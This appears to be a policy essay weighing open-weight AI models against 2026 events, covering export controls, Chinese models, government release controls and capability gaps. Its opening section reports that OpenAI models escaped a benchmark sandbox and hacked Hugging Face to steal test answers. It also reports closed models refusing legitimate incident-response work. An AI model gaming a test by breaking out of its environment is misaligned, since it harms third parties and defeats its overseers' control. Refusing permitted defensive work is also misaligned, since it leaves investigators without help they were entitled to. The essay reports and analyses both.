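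Hugging Face first tried closed models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. A month earlier, Williams had called Fable the most locked-down public model that Understanding AI had seen. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

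On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, which had been taking the ExploitGym test with their refusals reduced. They found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Lee wrote about it the next day in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark*. He noted that nobody had asked the models to do this, "at least not explicitly", and his subheading urged organisations to patch vulnerabilities quickly. The article's free opening covers the attack but not the investigation, and others connected the incident to open weights. Willison thought that restrictions on closed models might be making people less safe, because the restrictions hold back defenders while attackers use open models without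 limits.

Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has an interest in their reputation, and this is a single case with no comparison group. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by giving vetted investigators access to models with fewer refusals, but they could not so easily let investigators keep the evidence in-house. That benefit came from a large and very capable open model, the kind Lee feared the bill would discourage.

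The incident also bears on Lee's doubts about existential risk. In 2024 he agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted that AI systems would have either the ability or the motivation to gain power in the physical world. OpenAI's models broke into another company to improve a test score, so they did harm that nobody had requested without needing hostile intentions. But they gained control of computers, not of anything physical, and Hugging Face's staff removed them. The models were also closed, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack, and Hugging Face investigated it with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

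Still, GLM-5.2 was also the open model that AISI found most capable at cyber tasks, and attackers can download it as easily as Hugging Face did. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can, though they can still do much with it. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, while a mistake by a defender's agent might shut down a hospital's network. The events of 2026 support Lee's view that open models are useful for defence, but not his stronger suggestion that defence vastly outweighs attack.

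### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the hardest case for Lee. His July 2024 article mentions them only when quoting the bill's definition of critical harm, and his examples of misuse are truck bombs and cyberattacks. His argument addresses existential risks and ordinary ones, but humanity would survive a pandemic that killed millions, and such a pandemic would be too severe to count as an ordinary risk.

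His point about defence is also weaker here. A software company can send a patch to every customer within days, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and mass production, and people die in the meantime. Access to the same AI might speed up the research, but it would not remove those delays. Lee's own argument that physical experiments are slow applies to vaccine makers as much as to a rogue AI.

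AISI found that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Open models are only months behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists biology and cyberattacks as areas where removable safeguards are a concern.

The main reply is that a model should be judged by the risk it adds to what people can already do. In *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, Lee quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that laboratories can already create pandemic-causing viruses without AI. They recommend tighter laboratory security and continued regulation of the components needed to engineer viruses, and Lee says he advocated a similar approach in 2023. Such measures would work against attackers whether they use open models,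 closed models or no AI. A model that outperforms experts on a test also may not enable an amateur to produce a weapon, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI's comparison does not measure how much more an amateur could do with an open-weight model than with a textbook or a closed model.

The fact that skilled scientists can already make dangerous viruses is not very reassuring, because the fear is that AI will give the same ability to people who lack their skills, including troubleshooting. Comparing each new model with what is already available also becomes a weaker test with each release. Once one open model gives a certain amount of help, the next can give the same amount and add nothing, even if publishing the first was a mistake. Lee's case for controls on laboratories and materials is therefore strongest where those controls already work. Developers can't take back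 published weights if the controls fail, but they can wait to publish until the controls work.

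## DeepSeek, Chinese models and government control of releases

In his 2024 argument, Lee assumed that the strongest open-weight models would come from Meta. That became doubtful on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Lee spent the following week testing R1 and working out what it meant for American policy.

### R1 and Nvidia's shares

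Lee compared R1 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and with o1-pro, the strongest version of OpenAI's o1, which required a $200 subscription. He judged R1 to be level with Google's model and behind o1-pro. All three correctly answered trick questions that some models had gotten wrong a year earlier, such as whether two pounds of bricks weigh more than a pound of feathers. On ten public questions from SimpleBench, a test of common sense, R1 got three right, Google's model four and o1-pro five. In one question, a woman tapes the top sandwich of a stack to her walking stick and goes into another room. Only o1-pro's answer accounted for the sandwich falling apart on the way.

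Ten questions are too few to rank models that differ by one or two answers. The price difference was much clearer. OpenAI charged software developers $60 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from the standard o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, or 27 times less. Lee tested the pro version of o1. The tests he described measured reasoning, not whether R1 would help someone commit a crime.

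On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, which cut almost $600 billion from the chipmaker's value. In Understanding AI, Lee disagreed with the many people who blamed DeepSeek. He pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and that investors had taken a week to react to R1. He also expected cheaper AI to increase demand for chips, because people would use far more AI. He thought it more likely that somebody had tipped off traders about tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which Trump announced later that day. Shares in Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, did not fall again after the announcement. Lee admitted that he couldn't prove this.

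A simpler explanation for the delay is that many investors may only just have heard of DeepSeek. Lee himself reported that more than a million people had downloaded its app over the weekend. Tariffs alone also don't easily explain why Nvidia did so much worse than AMD, which relies on TSMC too but fell by only 6%. One of Lee's readers suggested that if DeepSeek could manage with a limited number of older chips, Nvidia's newest ones might look overpriced.

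### Export controls on chips

DeepSeek's training costs mattered more for policy than Nvidia's share price did. The Biden administration had restricted chip exports to stop Chinese companies from training leading models. Yet DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, with 2.8 million hours of chip time. Lee put the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. Meta had needed roughly ten times as many hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek reduced the computing required partly by using only a small fraction of V3's 671 billion parameters for each word fragment. SB 1047 would not have covered V3 even if DeepSeek had been a Californian company, because the training run cost about an eighteenth of the bill's $100 million threshold.

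Supporters of the export controls replied that DeepSeek had used the H800, a weakened Nvidia chip that the administration had since banned from sale to China. They said DeepSeek would probably have built a stronger model with better chips, and they expected the gap between American and Chinese companies to grow as Nvidia shipped more powerful chips to American customers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that even a small lead in 2026 and 2027 would be very valuable, because by then models might surpass humans at designing AI.

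Lee agreed that these arguments made sense "as far as they go," but after V3 he no longer found it plausible that the controls could deny the Chinese military the chips it needed to train useful models. He thought they could still slow China's civilian AI industry and its economy. That might make China a weaker opponent in a war, but it would also cause a lot of ill will, and Lee was "not convinced it's worth it."

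This is as close as Lee's freely available writing comes to a national-security argument about open models. His doubts about export controls don't amount to support for publishing weights, since someone could think chip controls are futile and still want American companies to keep their best models private. Lee's notes for the AI Summer episode on DeepSeek mention export controls but don't give his view of them.

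### What Chinese releases change

An American law that stops Meta from publishing a model can't stop American startups from downloading Chinese ones. A law like SB 1047 would therefore do less harm than Lee feared, because startups and researchers have another source of open weights. It would also be less useful, since criminals can download the Chinese models too.

Chinese models had taken the lead by the end of 2025 without any such law. That December, Williams wrote that none of the new American open-weight models had been as good as the top Chinese ones. The most downloaded family was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Airbnb's chief executive said his company relied on it a lot. But several people told Williams that their organisations could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. Some companies worry that somebody has tampered with the models' answers. Nobody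 can rule this out without the training data, though Lambert thinks the models are probably safe. Lee's worry about SB 1047 still fully applies to organisations that cannot use Chinese models, because they could not switch to one if Llama were unavailable.

### The government steps in on closed models

The Trump administration began restricting releases in the summer of 2026, starting with closed models. An export control directive on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier and had no way to limit them to Americans, so it withdrew them for everyone. Lee called this a de facto ban in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would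 relax the controls on Mythos. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Three days later, Lee wrote that the country had a de facto licensing system.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely in July, after government tests and meetings with officials, but the White House denied that companies needed its permission. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, pointing to an order of 2 June in which Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing. That was a statement about the law, and Lee's point was about how companies behaved. Anthropic had just lost two products within days of their launch, so OpenAI had good reason to wait even if it was free to go ahead. Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that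 officials were also choosing which organisations could use the latest models.

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing models before release. Xinhua, citing American media, reported that the framework covered voluntary testing of closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. It excluded American open-weight models unless their abilities advanced sharply. In 2024 Lee had feared a law that would burden open-weight models most, but two years later the burden fell on closed models. Excluding open models is reasonable while they trail closed ones that officials have already tested. But if an open model turns out to be dangerous, officials will probably learn this only after it is published.

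### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington that China was erasing America's lead. On a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On professional tasks marked by experts, however, Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

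Some of the excitement soon faded. A Semafor columnist called the early technical verdict "meh", because K3 was much worse than the top models at finding security flaws and used far more tokens than its American rivals. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz pointed out that a preliminary score for K3 fell exactly on the trend for Chinese models.

By then, officials were discussing how to keep American companies away from Chinese models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter defending open weights, which OpenAI later signed. Amodei did not sign it, but he also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his objection to the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. Forlini also doubted that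 anyone in the argument was disinterested. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Replit, a software company that signed the letter, buys AI from others and would welcome lower prices. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with K3.

Ball, by then at OpenAI, was the sharpest critic of open weights, calling them "inherently decelerationist" in a post quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Lambert took this to mean that free models threaten the income of the companies that build the most advanced ones. But he described Ball as personally supportive of open models, and according to The Decoder, Ball considered calls to ban open source among the "dumber motifs" of AI policy. Ball predicted that the administration would instead create enough legal uncertainty to put companies off Chinese models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had an interest in criticism like Ball's, since Chinese developers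 were putting pressure on its prices.

Lee does not appear to have taken a public side on a ban, though the available podcast notes end six weeks before K3.

### Limiting a model that anyone can download

A ban could not recall K3's weights, but the model's size gives governments some influence over who uses it. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most users have to rent access from a company that runs it. On the day the weights came out, Willison noted that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official suggests that the Commerce Department could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. The department used the same powers in 2024 against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. A hosting ban would affect ordinary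 businesses, but attackers could use their own servers or a foreign host.

The same official wants the government to test Chinese models and publish the results before restricting them. The Commerce Department's testing centre has found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further, proposing that every model, open or closed, pass safety tests before entering the American market. China already screens foreign and domestic models, though for political content. Public results would help cautious businesses choose a model, but people could still download an open-weight model that failed.

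Other proposals would punish Chinese companies for copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil models legitimately. The think tank CNAS (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale copying through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, but Moonshot denied it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, and withdrew it after three days. Lambert thought this timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had made any difference to K3.

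Sanctions might make the next Chinese model harder to build, but they would not affect K3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one option officials considered was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to a company but not what they may download from it. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its intrusion.

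Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list over distillation. In November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the administration was considering a milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, but it is closer to what Ball predicted than to a ban.

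### The two-tier forecast and the measured gap

Lee predicted that open models would be much weaker if SB 1047 became law, based on his judgement about costs and liability. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the gap between open and closed models at the end of 2026 can't test that prediction, though it does show how far apart they are without the law.

Raschka calculates a model's lag by counting back from the date its weights became public to the first date a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that rates old and new models on one scale.

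| Open-weight model | Country | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had risen from 64 to 93 days by 3 December.

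Other methods give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test scores into an index and found an average gap of about four months, Mozilla reported in September. Epoch's estimate for cyber abilities alone is six to seven months. Mozilla made its own estimate from the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. For example, when a closed model could manage 12 hours of work, an open one could manage about seven.

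All these figures leave out models that companies have not released, and test scores may overstate how good open models are, as K3's critics argued. Even so, the best Chinese models are not "much weaker", a description that fits American open models better. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Lee wrote his article, and Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind at release. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but a company that can't use Chinese models now faces something like the market Lee predicted, even though the law he expected to cause it never took effect.

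The shrinking Chinese lag also counts against the prediction that export controls would steadily widen the gap. It does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up faster with more chips. They may also have evaded the controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said Moonshot gained access to advanced chips, partly through computer clusters in Thailand.
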